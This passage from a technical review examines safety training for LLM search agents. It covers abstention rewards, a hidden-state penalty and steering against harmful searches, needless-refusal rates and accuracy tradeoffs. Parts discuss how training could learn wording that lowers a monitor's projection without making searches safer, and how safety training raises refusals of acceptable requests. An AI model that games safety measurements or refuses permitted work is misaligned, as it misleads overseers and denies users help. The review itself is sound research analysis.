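Before this training begins, Zhang and colleagues run an ordinary search agent on the question to estimate $p_q$, its chance of answering correctly. The new agent earns more for abstaining on harder questions. Lowering the exponent $\gamma$, which they call the courage factor, reduces that reward. If $p_q$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 1, abstaining earns 0.7 before the correction $P$, while answering earns 0.3 on average. With $\gamma=0.2$, abstaining earns only 0.21, so the agent should answer. The break-even chance of being right falls from 50% to about 25%.

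The correction $P$ depends on how often the agent abstains across the training batch. Suppose the estimates imply that it should abstain on 25% of questions, but it abstains on 50%. The reward for abstaining on the example question then drops from 0.21 to −0.19, below the 0 for a wrong answer. If the agent abstains on only 12.5%, the reward rises to 0.61. Zhang and colleagues smooth the correction over time so that random fluctuations affect it less.

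The best results came from first training the model to imitate 5,000 successful search rollouts from a stronger model. The table shows the average outcome on three sets of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

AWA-RL removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The fixed reward removed about as many but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Zhang and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, and a developer still has to find a suitable value of $\gamma$ by experiment.

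### From missing evidence to harmful requests

An agent trained to abstain would not necessarily refuse harmful requests. Its reward for abstaining falls as its chance of finding the answer rises, so it has the least incentive to abstain when dangerous information is easy to find. A safety reward has to depend on what the answer would allow someone to do. The right time to stop also differs. An agent should usually search before deciding that evidence is missing, and Yang, Zeng and Li add a reward for retrieving the relevant passages even if the agent then abstains. When a request is plainly harmful, each additional search adds risk.

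The lesson about GRPO does apply here. Suppose every rollout for a harmful request is either a bare refusal, worth 1 under Zhan and colleagues' scoring, or an unsafe answer, worth −1.5. Changing the penalty to −15 would not change the advantages. A harsher penalty can change them only in groups that contain a third score, such as one for a more helpful safe response. A developer who wants the size of the penalty to matter would have to stop dividing by the standard deviation or use PPO.

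The batch correction could also help limit needless refusals. A developer who mixes harmful and acceptable requests knows roughly how many of each are in a batch, and could lower the reward for refusing whenever the agent refuses too many. The correction would have to track the two kinds of request separately, because an agent could meet a single overall target by refusing acceptable requests and answering harmful ones. None of these teams tested such a reward on harmful requests.

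## Penalising internal signs of a harmful search

Rewards for safe answers and queries require harmful requests in the training data and a judge model to score the rollouts. Yang and colleagues use neither during training. They train their agent only on ordinary questions and reduce its reward when a calculation inside a copy of the model indicates that a harmful search is about to begin.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. A hidden state is therefore a point in 3,584-dimensional space, and a linear direction is an arrow in that space. Moving hidden states along a single direction can sometimes change one kind of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses. The projection of a hidden state onto a direction measures how far the state lies along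 the arrow, and is negative when it lies the opposite way.

### Computing a direction for harmful searches

Yang and colleagues record the hidden state at the tag that opens the first search query. They average the states from a set of harmful cases and a set of harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf d}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}.$$

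They tried two ways of choosing the cases, using 600 harmful instructions. What we call the request direction compares harmful requests with harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a meal, and the model has to search first in both cases. The search-first direction compares the same harmful requests under two conditions. The model either has to search immediately, or is free to decline and then searches for something harmless.

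The search-first direction worked best for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.2-3B rarely searches after a refusal, so the team had too few cases to compute this direction and used the request direction instead. All the directions come from the instruction-tuned models, before any search training.

Both conditions use the same requests, so differences in topic can't explain the search-first direction. But only one condition includes a refusal before the search, so the direction may partly reflect whether a refusal came first, and not just how harmful the coming query is.

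### Steering the model along the direction

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, Yang and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden states in one layer while the model was writing:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha\hat{\mathbf d}.$$

This is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. They steered the instruction-tuned models on 271 other harmful requests, again forcing a search first. The table gives the average safety score of the queries, from 0 to 100, and how many of the 267 the judge rated safe.

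| Model and direction | Layer | Strength | Query safety | Safe queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no steering | – | – | 36.1 | 78 |
| Qwen, search-first direction | 14 | +2 | 64.5 | 158 |
| Qwen, search-first direction | 14 | +1 | 43.4 | 99 |
| Qwen, search-first direction | 14 | −1 | 29.8 | 67 |
| Qwen, search-first direction | 18 | +2 | 41.8 | 98 |
| Qwen, request direction | 26 | +2 | 52.4 | 127 |
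| Qwen, refusal direction | 26 | +2 | 66.5 | 178 |
| Llama, no steering | – | – | 27.6 | 57 |
| Llama, request direction | 20 | +2 | 54.5 | 132 |
| Llama, request direction | 20 | −2 | 18.8 | 38 |

With the best setting for Qwen, about 22% of the queries were for the "legal consequences" of the activity and about 17% were for its "ethical implications". The refusal direction, which earlier research had identified, scored slightly higher by making the model write refusals inside the search query, but such queries are useless even though they are safe. The search-first direction is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, so moving a state along one barely moves it along the other. A model can therefore change what it searches for without becoming more inclined to refuse.

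The scores for the best settings probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team chose those settings using the same 271 requests. Qwen's result also depends heavily on the layer. Llama's varies less, with scores between 51.8 and 54.5 at layers 20, 22 and 26.

Adding the direction made queries safer, and subtracting it made them less safe. This is the opposite of what the formula implies, under which the direction points towards the harmful cases. The steering experiments may have used the opposite sign. Alternatively, the direction may reflect how harmful the request appears to the model, in which case strengthening it could make the model more cautious. This second explanation fits the request direction best, because its two sets of cases differ in how harmful the request appears.

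A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on harmless reasoning examples. The models then fulfilled about twice as many harmful requests, yet a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy using the models' hidden states. If the Oxford direction also tracks how harmful a request appears to the model, a larger projection isn't necessarily a bad sign.

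### Movement during search training

Yang and colleagues found that hidden states moved steadily along these same directions during search training. After 200 steps of GRPO, the hidden states at the start of a forced search projected about 2.5 times as far towards what the team identifies as the harmful end as they had before training. They conclude that search training moves queries along a direction the instruction-tuned model already has, rather than creating new harmful representations.

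The ratio does not show how large the movement was, because 2.5 times a small projection may still be small. The team measured the movement at layers 28 and 24, although steering worked best at layers 14 and 20. Many things inside a model change steadily during training, so one of them could change alongside the decline in safety without causing it. A more direct test would reverse the movement in a trained agent and check whether its queries become safe again.

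### The penalty step by step

The penalty works as follows:

1. The agent attempts an ordinary question and earns the usual task reward.
2. The software cuts off the rollout at the tag that opens a search query.
3. A frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model processes the remaining text. Its weights never change.
4. The software takes the copy's hidden state at that tag, from layer 14 for Qwen or layer 20 for Llama, scales it to length 1, and computes its projection onto the direction.
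5. A negative projection counts as zero. The software multiplies a positive one by 16 and subtracts the result from the task reward.

In symbols, the penalty and the final reward are

$$p=\max(0,\ \hat{\mathbf h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf d}),\qquad r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda p,$$

with $\lambda=16$. GRPO then updates the agent in the usual way. The calculation takes one pass through the frozen copy and adds only 0.3% to the computation in each step. A judge would have to write out a verdict for every query.

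Using a frozen copy also removes an easy way to avoid the penalty. If the software measured the agent's own hidden states, training could lower the projection by changing the agent's internal processing but not its searches. With a frozen copy, the projection can fall only if the agent writes different text.

Since both vectors have length 1, the projection is the cosine of the angle between them. For ordinary queries on the harmful side, it averaged about 0.04, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Multiplied by 16, even this small projection becomes a penalty of 0.64, so a correct, well-formed answer earns 0.36 instead of 1.

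A wrong answer earns between 0.1 and 0.3 under the team's reward schedule. Once the projection exceeds 0.044, a correct answer earns less than an unpenalised wrong answer whose rollout retrieved the right passage. Suppose five attempts at a question all use the correct format. One is correct with no penalty and earns 1, and another is correct with a projection of 0.05 and earns 0.2. The other three are wrong and earn 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. GRPO gives the penalised correct answer an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two wrong answers that earned 0.2.

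Yang and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 16 and 32 and chose the one that best improved query safety while preserving accuracy. Judge ratings thus helped select the direction and strength of the penalty, though training needs no judge.

### Results after 200 steps

The table compares the starting models with agents trained using the penalty, all forced to search first. Higher scores are safer.

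| Model and measure | Starting model | Agent trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen, query safety | 37.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama, refusal | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama, answer safety | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama, query safety | 22.5 | 24.8 |

The agents ended up about as safe as the models they started from, or slightly safer, except that Llama's refusal score was 4.4 points lower. The penalty therefore seems to prevent most of the loss of safety that search training would otherwise cause, and Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on Natural Questions barely fell.

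The penalty restores only the starting models' level of safety, which was already low when they had to search first. Forced searches therefore remain unsafe, with query-safety scores of 39.7 and 24.8. Steering reached 64.5 and 54.5 in a similar test.

The training was also lighter than in the main experiments, with 32 questions per step instead of 512 and a KL penalty ten times as strong. A control run suggests that these settings don't explain the improvement. The team replaced the direction with a random one, and none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection. The penalty was therefore always zero, and the agent's queries were no safer than after ordinary training.

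The random-direction control produced a penalty of zero, so it can't show what penalising a different direction would do. Yang and colleagues nevertheless take it as evidence that the penalty has to use the right direction. Their claim that harmless queries fall on the negative side of any random boundary can't be right either, because reversing the random direction would have made all 30,016 projections positive. A better control would use a random direction and shift the cut-off so that it penalised as many queries as the real direction did.

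### Why ordinary questions are enough

Penalising harmful searches provides a training signal even on trivia questions, because the direction does not separate harmful from harmless cases perfectly. Across all of training, 9.7% of Qwen's ordinary queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell on the harmful side and incurred a penalty.

Most of Qwen's penalties came early in training. In the first 25 steps, about 65% of its queries had a positive projection, which accounts for about 8 percentage points of its 9.7% average. By step 50, the share was below 1%. Llama's penalties were concentrated in the 27% of its batches that contained any positive projections. Given Llama's average, about half of the queries in those batches must have been penalised.

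The direction is therefore a poor detector of harm on ordinary questions, at least at first. This is less surprising for Qwen because of how the team computed its direction. A trivia question leads straight to a search without a refusal first, much like a harmful request with a forced search. The cut-off at zero is also somewhat arbitrary. If the average projection were 0.03 for harmful cases and 0.01 for harmless ones, both would count as harmful, but a cut-off of 0.02 would separate them.

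During those early steps, the agent loses reward even on harmless questions. It can avoid the loss by changing what it writes before searching, or perhaps by not searching at all. If a rollout without a search is not penalised, a correct answer from memory earns 0.8, more than twice the 0.36 for a correct answer after a search with an average positive projection. The good accuracy on Natural Questions suggests that the agents kept searching, but the frequency of searches would be a more direct check.

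Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had internalised the signal by step 50. Alternatively, it may have settled on an opening that happens to keep the projection negative. Either way, the agent trained on almost the ordinary reward for the remaining 150 steps, and its queries were still as safe as the starting model's at the end, even though ordinary search training can do visible damage within 50 steps.

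Zhu and colleagues avoid charging harmless examples at the start by penalising movement instead of position. Their method is for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and it adds this term to the training loss:

$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big[(\mathbf h_\ell-\mathbf h_{\text{base},\ell})\cdot\hat{\mathbf S}_\ell\big]^2.$$

Here $\mathbf h_\ell$ is the current model's hidden state at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf h_{\text{base},\ell}$ is the original model's, $\hat{\mathbf S}_\ell$ is a direction that separates refusal from compliance, $M$ is the set of penalised layers and $\gamma$ is the strength. The term is zero for every example before training begins, and squaring it makes the sign of the direction irrelevant. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 25.3% without the penalty, but lowered it to 11.3% with the penalty.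 Accuracy on a hard science test was lower with the penalty, at 31.3% compared with 35.7% without it.

### A measurement taken before the query exists

The Oxford penalty depends on the hidden state at the opening tag, before the agent has written the query. Suppose two rollouts about money laundering contain identical text up to that tag, then one searches for the legal penalties and the other for ways to hide cash from a bank. Their projections are the same, so they lose the same amount of reward. The frozen copy's state may reflect what that copy would probably search for next, but not the query the agent goes on to write.

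GRPO further limits the penalty's effect because it compares each rollout's reward with the group average. Projections within a group can differ only if the agent wrote something different before the search. If all five rollouts have a projection of 0.04, each reward and the group average fall by 0.64, so the penalty has no effect on the update.

The penalty can therefore favour some ways of reasoning before a search over others. The update also reinforces the queries that follow, and a more cautious style may carry over to harmful requests. But when the agent has to start its response with a search, it does no reasoning before the query, so any gain in that test must come indirectly, through changes to the shared weights. Nobody has yet traced how those changes would produce a gain.

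Measuring the hidden state at the tag that closes the query would let the penalty depend on the query itself. A developer could also score the text separately, as *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) does for reasoning models. It combines a reward for hidden states that move towards a safe region with a reward for a safe final response, because the two don't always match.

### Pressure on the measurement

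Yang and colleagues tested the penalised agents with the same forced search they had used to diagnose the problem. For Qwen, that search also helped define the direction. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a situation the method was built around than for longer conversations, tasks split into innocent-looking steps, or attacks designed with the penalty in mind, which the team leaves as an open question.

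Reinforcement learning favours any text that lowers the projection, whether or not the searches become safer. The best evidence that measurements from a frozen copy can withstand this pressure comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to retract or correct its own false claims. Small classifiers applied to a frozen copy's hidden states supplied most of the reward, at about a ninetieth of the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. As judged by Gemini, which was not part of the reward during this training, the full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Most of that gain came from correcting claims while the model was in use, as the trained model by itself hallucinated 10% less.

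In that case, learning the intended behaviour was evidently easier than fooling the classifiers. Prasad and colleagues caution that further optimisation could change this. Their classifiers also processed the finished correction, so the model had less room to score well with bad text than it would have if the measurement had stopped before the query.

Using a single layer may be another weakness. When Zhu and colleagues penalised shifts in the hidden states of layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, those states barely moved, but the model did not become safe again because later layers had still shifted. Widening the penalty to layers 19 to 32 cut the rate of harmful answers from 20.3% to 10.0%, the same as before fine-tuning. A search agent can't shift the layers of a frozen copy, but it could learn wording that lowers the projection at layer 14 while other layers still show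 signs of a harmful search. Yang and colleagues suggest averaging the projection over several layers, which would make such wording harder to find.

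## What safety training costs in accuracy, helpfulness and refusals

Yang and colleagues report that their penalty barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions. Zhan and colleagues report the same for their safety rewards, along with a very large drop in harmful output. But safety training can also make an agent's answers less useful or lead it to refuse requests it should accept, and accuracy on trivia questions doesn't measure either effect. These results alone therefore don't show that a developer can make a search agent safe with almost no drawbacks.

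### The reported results

Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, trained using PPO with safety rewards, had a harmful rate of at most 2.2% on each of the three sets of harmful requests, compared with 32.4% to 87.3% for the answer-only agent. Both agents scored 54.9% exact match on TriviaQA, and the safety-trained agent did slightly better on HotpotQA (39.8% against 38.3%) and Bamboogle (40.8% against 38.7%).

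The same rewards worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model. After safety training, its rates of harmful responses were 14.3%, 15.0% and 48.9%, the last on the disguised requests in WildTeaming. Its accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the answer-only agent's on each question set.

The table compares these results with those Shen and colleagues report for their retrained version and for COMPASS. Each cell gives two averages over three test sets, the first for the answer-only agent and the second for the safety-trained agent.

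| Agent | Judge | Harmful rate (%) | Helpfulness given safety | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Qwen 7B, PPO | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.0 → 1.4 | 2.56 → 2.50 | 44.0 → 45.2 |
| The same agents | Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.5 → 9.6 | 2.37 → 2.26 | 44.0 → 45.2 |
| Original, Qwen 7B, GRPO | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6 → 0.7 | 2.26 → 2.51 | 45.2 → 45.3 |
| Original, Qwen 3B, PPO | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.8 → 26.1 | 2.56 → 2.43 | 37.6 → 37.4 |
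| Retrained, Qwen 7B | GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 → 20.0 | 2.15 → 2.52 | 34.1 → 33.1 |
| The same agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4 → 31.7 | 1.86 → 2.04 | 34.1 → 33.1 |
| Retrained, Llama 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 43.9 → 24.8 | 1.68 → 2.02 | 31.1 → 31.2 |
| COMPASS, Qwen 7B | GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 → 18.0 | 2.15 → 2.49 | 34.1 → 35.3 |
| COMPASS, Llama 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 43.9 → 14.6 | 1.68 → 2.05 | 31.1 → 34.1 |

In the abstract of their latest revision, Zhan and colleagues report that harmful output fell by over 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the abstract of their conference version, they reported a reduction of over 70% and did not specify a model. That figure was correct for the larger agent, whose harmful rates in that version were 79% to 91% below the answer-only agent's, but too high for the smaller agent on WildTeaming, where the reduction was 45%.

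The 90% figure also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the larger agent's harmful rates were between 5.9% and 15.7%, which is 79% to 85% lower than the answer-only agent's. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used for the 90% figure, also supplied the training reward, so a reduction of about 80% is the more cautious estimate for this agent.

### Are the safe answers less helpful?

The largest apparent loss of helpfulness is on WildTeaming, where the average helpfulness score of the 7-billion-parameter agent's safe responses fell from 2.88 to 2.16. However, the two averages cover very different sets of responses, because the answer-only agent responded safely to only about 64 of the 500 requests and the safety-trained agent to about 490. Those 64 requests may have been unusually easy to answer both safely and helpfully, and the answer-only agent has no helpfulness score for the rest.

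Zhan and colleagues' formal training objective, safety-weighted helpfulness, avoids this problem by counting every unsafe response as zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_iH_i=(1-\text{harmful rate})\times(\text{helpfulness given safety}).$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and $H_i$ is the helpfulness score. By this measure, the agent improved from 0.37 to 2.12 on WildTeaming and from 1.72 to 2.63 on RRB. The measure favors cautious agents, because one that bluntly refused everything would score 1.0. The safety-trained agent did much better than that, and its average of about 2 on WildTeaming corresponds to a response that gives no direct help but educates the user about safety.

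Scores from different judges conflict on whether safety training made the safe answers more helpful. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, helpfulness rose by 0.14 points on RRB and 0.41 on StrongREJECT. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell by 0.11 on RRB and 0.23 on WildTeaming, and did not change on StrongREJECT. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how GPT-OSS-20B scores answers. The results for the retrained Qwen agents were more consistent. Shen and colleagues used three judges, and all three gave the safety-trained agent's safe answers higher helpfulness scores on every test set, although most of the gains were small with the two stronger judges. Overall, there is little sign that safety training made responses to harmful requests less useful, and only weak evidence that it made the safe responses more useful.

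### A second team's retraining

Shen and colleagues' retrained Qwen agent had an average harmful rate of 20.0%, far below the answer-only agent's 57.8% but far above the 1.4% in Zhan and colleagues' latest revision. The average in the conference version was 8.5%, so the discrepancy is smaller if that version's figures are the better ones.

The results for Llama 3.1-8B are worse. The safety-trained agent had an average harmful rate of 24.8%, compared with 19.1% for the plain model without a search tool, so safety training did not make up for the harm that came with search. The agent's rate was lower than the plain model's on WildTeaming (35.9% against 42.2%) but about four times as high on StrongREJECT (19.8% against 4.8%). COMPASS had a lower average rate than the plain model, at 14.6%, although its rate on StrongREJECT was still one percentage point higher.

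Several differences between the studies could explain the gap for Qwen, and the published figures allow a partial check of some of them.

Each team also rescored its agents using a version of Claude as the judge. The average for the safety-trained agent rose to 9.6% in the original study and 31.7% in the second. Changing the judge therefore didn't remove the gap between the studies, which grew from about 19 points to 22. But the teams used different versions of Claude, and the second team's could be stricter. If it rejected about a quarter of the responses that the first would accept, that alone would produce gaps of roughly the observed size for both the answer-only and the safety-trained agents. Settling this would require having one judge score both teams' responses.

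**The judge's instructions.** Zhan and colleagues tell the judge to look for a long list of harms, including defamation, privacy violations and election misinformation. Shen and colleagues list fewer, mainly crime, violence, weapons, drugs, hate speech and self-harm, and tell the judge that refusing an illegal request is always safe. The narrower list should, if anything, produce lower harmful rates, so it is unlikely to explain why Shen and colleagues' rates are higher.

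The accuracy figures suggest that the agent's set-up matters. The plain Qwen model averaged 30.6% exact match in the first study and 29.7% in the second, so the tests seem comparable. The untrained agents scored 34.8% and 28.4%, which means the two set-ups already differed before any training. Both teams retrieved passages the same way, but Zhan and colleagues' agent reasons and searches in one continuous text, while Shen and colleagues' untrained agent follows separate prompts for writing queries, extracting evidence and answering. Different prompts could also change how readily an agent complies with a harmful request.

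Answer-only training raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the first study and 5.7 in the second. The second team's training was therefore less effective even without safety rewards, and the same weakness could have limited the effect of the safety rewards. Shen and colleagues write that they used the same hyperparameters as for their Search-R1 agent, but they do not list the KL coefficient or the safety reward weights, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone how closely they followed the original settings.

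Chance may also have contributed. Repeating the original training several times with the original code would show how much the harmful rate varies from run to run.

These uncertainties also affect the comparison between the two safety methods. With Qwen, COMPASS had a lower average harmful rate than the retrained agent under every judge, by 2.0 points with GPT-4o-mini, 4.3 with Qwen3-Max and 3.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under GPT-4o-mini, most of this advantage was on RRB and almost none on WildTeaming, while under the other two judges most of it was on WildTeaming. The team that developed COMPASS also produced the retrained agent, as a reproduction of a competing method. If that agent had been as safe as the original appears to be, COMPASS would have come second. COMPASS has a clearer lead with Llama, and it needed far less computation.

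### Refusing acceptable requests

To test for needless refusals, Zhan and colleagues took 30 OR-Bench prompts from each of ten categories. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the refusals and GPT-OSS-20B to score safety and helpfulness.

The untrained agent needlessly refused 5.4% of the prompts, and answer-only training lowered the rate to 1.0%. The safety-trained agent refused 12.1%, or about 36 of the 300, which is more than twice the untrained agent's rate. With the flat reward and the query term, the rate was 27.3%.

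Zhan and colleagues point out that 12.1% is low compared with the rates OR-Bench reported for older models, which were over 40% for the Qwen-1.5 series and over 90% for the Claude 3 series. For a developer deciding whether to use safety rewards, the untrained and answer-only agents are a more useful comparison because they were given the same test.

They also argue that some refusals are reasonable responses to ambiguous prompts. In their example, a user making a YouTube video wants to order harmless compounds that look like a dangerous reaction when mixed. The agent declines to explain how to imitate dangerous reactions, but offers safe alternatives that would still look impressive. OR-Bench counts this as a refusal, though the user may get what they wanted.

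This is only one example, but it seems fairly typical judging by the helpfulness scores. The safe responses averaged 3.62 for the answer-only agent, 3.49 for the safety-trained agent and 2.96 for the flat-reward agent. If the agents' safe answers are equally helpful whenever they don't refuse, averaging about 3.65, then refusals must average about 2.4 for the safety-trained agent and about 1.3 for the flat-reward agent. A bare refusal scores 1. By this rough estimate, the helpfulness reward more than halved the number of needless refusals and made the remaining ones considerably more informative.

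Even informative refusals can affect many users, because acceptable requests usually outnumber harmful ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 risky-sounding requests, of which 50 are harmful. On RRB, Claude rated 34.5% of the answer-only agent's responses harmful, compared with 7.2% of the safety-trained agent's. At these rates and the refusal rates from OR-Bench, safety training would prevent about 14 harmful answers and cause about 105 additional refusals of acceptable requests. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if the harmful answers concern weapons, but not if they concern minor tax evasion.

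Studies of models without search suggest that safety training often increases refusals of harmless prompts. *PolicyAlign* (2026) compares training methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Zhan and colleagues also used. The original model complied with 94.4% of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Compliance fell to 81.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 84.0% after training with AlphaAlign, and 88.8% after the study's own method, which trains the model on its responses under a written safety policy. The search agent's refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 12.1%, a change similar in size to the smallest of these drops, although the prompts and scoring may differ.

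The 12.1% figure could also change considerably if Zhan and colleagues trained the agent again. Lee and colleagues trained the same Qwen model twice, without search and with different random seeds, rewarding it for avoiding harm and for being helpful on harmless prompts. The original model refused 17.9% of a harder set of OR-Bench prompts, while the two trained models refused 70.2% and 26.6%. On ordinary instructions, the trained models won 44.1% and 46.5% of comparisons with the original, so a test of general helpfulness would hardly have distinguished the two trained models from each other.

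In another pair of runs, a second judge scored the uncertain responses. One of the resulting models refused 74.3% of the hard prompts and the other refused 17.7%. The second model avoided needless refusals by remaining almost as unsafe as before. Harmful requests succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the original model. The rates of refusing acceptable requests and giving harmful answers therefore need to be measured on the same training run, ideally with several runs per method.

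A refusal rate doesn't show how often an agent gives harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that one agent, DrugAgent, gave recognisably worded refusals to an average of 8.7% of harmful requests, yet only 1.3% of the attacks succeeded. The remaining responses were neither clear refusals nor successful harmful answers.

OR-Bench results are available only for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agents trained with PPO. Shen and colleagues tested COMPASS on harmful requests and trivia questions, as Yang and colleagues did with their penalty. Neither team measured how often its agents refuse acceptable requests, so it is unknown which of the three methods is least prone to needless refusals.

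### What the accuracy figures leave out

The claim that safety training preserves accuracy rests on fairly small tests. Suppose exactly one of two agents is right on 20% of the 500 questions from TriviaQA or HotpotQA. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a measured change of zero is compatible with a real loss of almost 4 points. With Bamboogle's 125 questions, the real loss could be almost 8 points. Testing each agent three times, as Zhan and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the questions stay the same.

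The gain on Bamboogle is 2.1 points, or fewer than three questions. Zhan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that safety training helps the agent generalise to unfamiliar questions.

The retrained Qwen agent's exact match fell by 3.4 points on TriviaQA, rose by 0.4 on HotpotQA and didn't change on Bamboogle. Its F1 score fell on all three, by 2.9, 1.7 and 2.8 points. Each drop could be noise, but together they suggest that safety training may have lowered this agent's scores by two or three points.

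Averages can also hide changes in what an agent does well. Safety training barely changed the retrained Llama agent's average accuracy, which was 31.2% instead of 31.1%. But its exact-match score rose by 7.8 points on TriviaQA, where a single fact is enough, and fell by 3.6 points on HotpotQA and 4.0 on Bamboogle, which require combining facts. Someone who uses a search agent for complicated questions would probably notice the decline.

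The averaging method can change which agent ranks first. Shen and colleagues report that COMPASS had the highest average exact match with Qwen, at 35.3%, ahead of the answer-only agent at 34.1% and the retrained safety agent at 33.1%. Their average gives Bamboogle the same weight as the two larger sets, and COMPASS answered nine more Bamboogle questions correctly than either of the other agents. If every question counts equally, the answer-only agent leads with 37.2%, followed by COMPASS with 36.4% and the retrained safety agent with 35.9%. COMPASS also had an advantage because it could take up to six steps, while the other two agents could search only three times.

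A larger problem is that the questions ask for names, places and dates, and very few resemble a request that a safety reward would discourage. An agent could learn to answer vaguely whenever a question mentions drugs, explosives or fraud and still keep its full score. OR-Bench comes closer to these subjects, but it has no reference answers, so a judge can rate a response as safe and fully helpful even if its facts are wrong.

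Safety training could plausibly reduce accuracy on legitimate questions about dangerous subjects by discouraging searches. The safety-trained agent searched on fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests. If it searched as rarely on legitimate questions, it would answer almost all of them from memory. On TriviaQA, the plain Qwen model scored 39.2% from memory, compared with 54.9% for the trained search agents, so the loss could be substantial.

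Results from other kinds of agents suggest that accuracy and safety don't trade off at a fixed rate. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* compared scientific agents with the language models inside them, measuring accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent gained 6 points of accuracy, while the success rate of harmful requests rose by 18 points. DrugAgent lost 34 points of accuracy, and its harmful success rate rose by 70 points. STELLA gained 14 points of accuracy with no change in harmful success. The agents were not safety-trained for this comparison, but the results show that a stable accuracy score is weak evidence about safety, so each has to be measured directly.

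A better test of safety training's drawbacks would use legitimate questions that concern hazardous subjects but have short, checkable answers. For example, a pharmacist might ask which common painkiller is most likely to damage the liver in an overdose, and exact match could score the answer "paracetamol". Researchers could give the same questions to the untrained, answer-only and safety-trained agents and record whether each one searches. This would distinguish three possible problems: refusing to answer, answering without searching, and searching but answering incorrectly.

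## From question answering to deep research on the open web

Most of the evidence on safety rewards for search comes from agents that answer short questions after a few searches of Wikipedia. Long reports need a different kind of reward, and the live web exposes the model to material that an encyclopedia leaves out.

### Rewarding a report instead of an answer

Exact match needs a short reference answer, which doesn't exist for a report on how criminals launder money through property. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) says long reports are hard to evaluate for this reason. Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one.

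Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, describe an 8-billion-parameter deep-research agent trained with rubrics. The score of a report $y$ on a question $x$ is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k}w_k\,J(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k},$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $J$ is the judge's verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1 on how well the report fits the criterion. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

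Suppose the rubric for the money-laundering report gives a weight of 3 to naming the main methods, 2 to citing a source for each claim, 1 to explaining how banks detect the methods, and −2 to copying long passages. A report that does everything well except its citations, which are patchy and earn half credit, scores (3 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 0.83. If it also copies long passages, its score falls to 0.5.

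Before training, the software searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes the initial criteria from the results. During training, GPT-4.1 compares the agent's latest rollouts and adds new criteria. Some of these reward useful facts that a rollout has found, and others penalise tricks such as copying text to make citations look accurate. Shao and colleagues keep only the added criteria on which the rollouts' scores vary most. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead organises the evidence into a tree and generates both the question and its rubric from it.

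The DR Tulu agent started as Qwen3-8B. It was first fine-tuned to imitate 16,000 rollouts from GPT-5, which included long reports and short answers, and then trained with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. On four tests of long answers, it averaged 65.6, compared with 31.9 for Qwen3-8B with the same tools and no further training, and 14.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent. Search-R1 uses an older model, but its low score suggests that training on questions with short answers is poor preparation for writing reports. Safety training on short answers may transfer to reports just as poorly.

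The main text of *DR Tulu* describes no safety reward or safety data. Shao and colleagues do warn that deep-research agents could spread misinformation if developers deploy them without safeguards, and they recommend human oversight in high-stakes settings.

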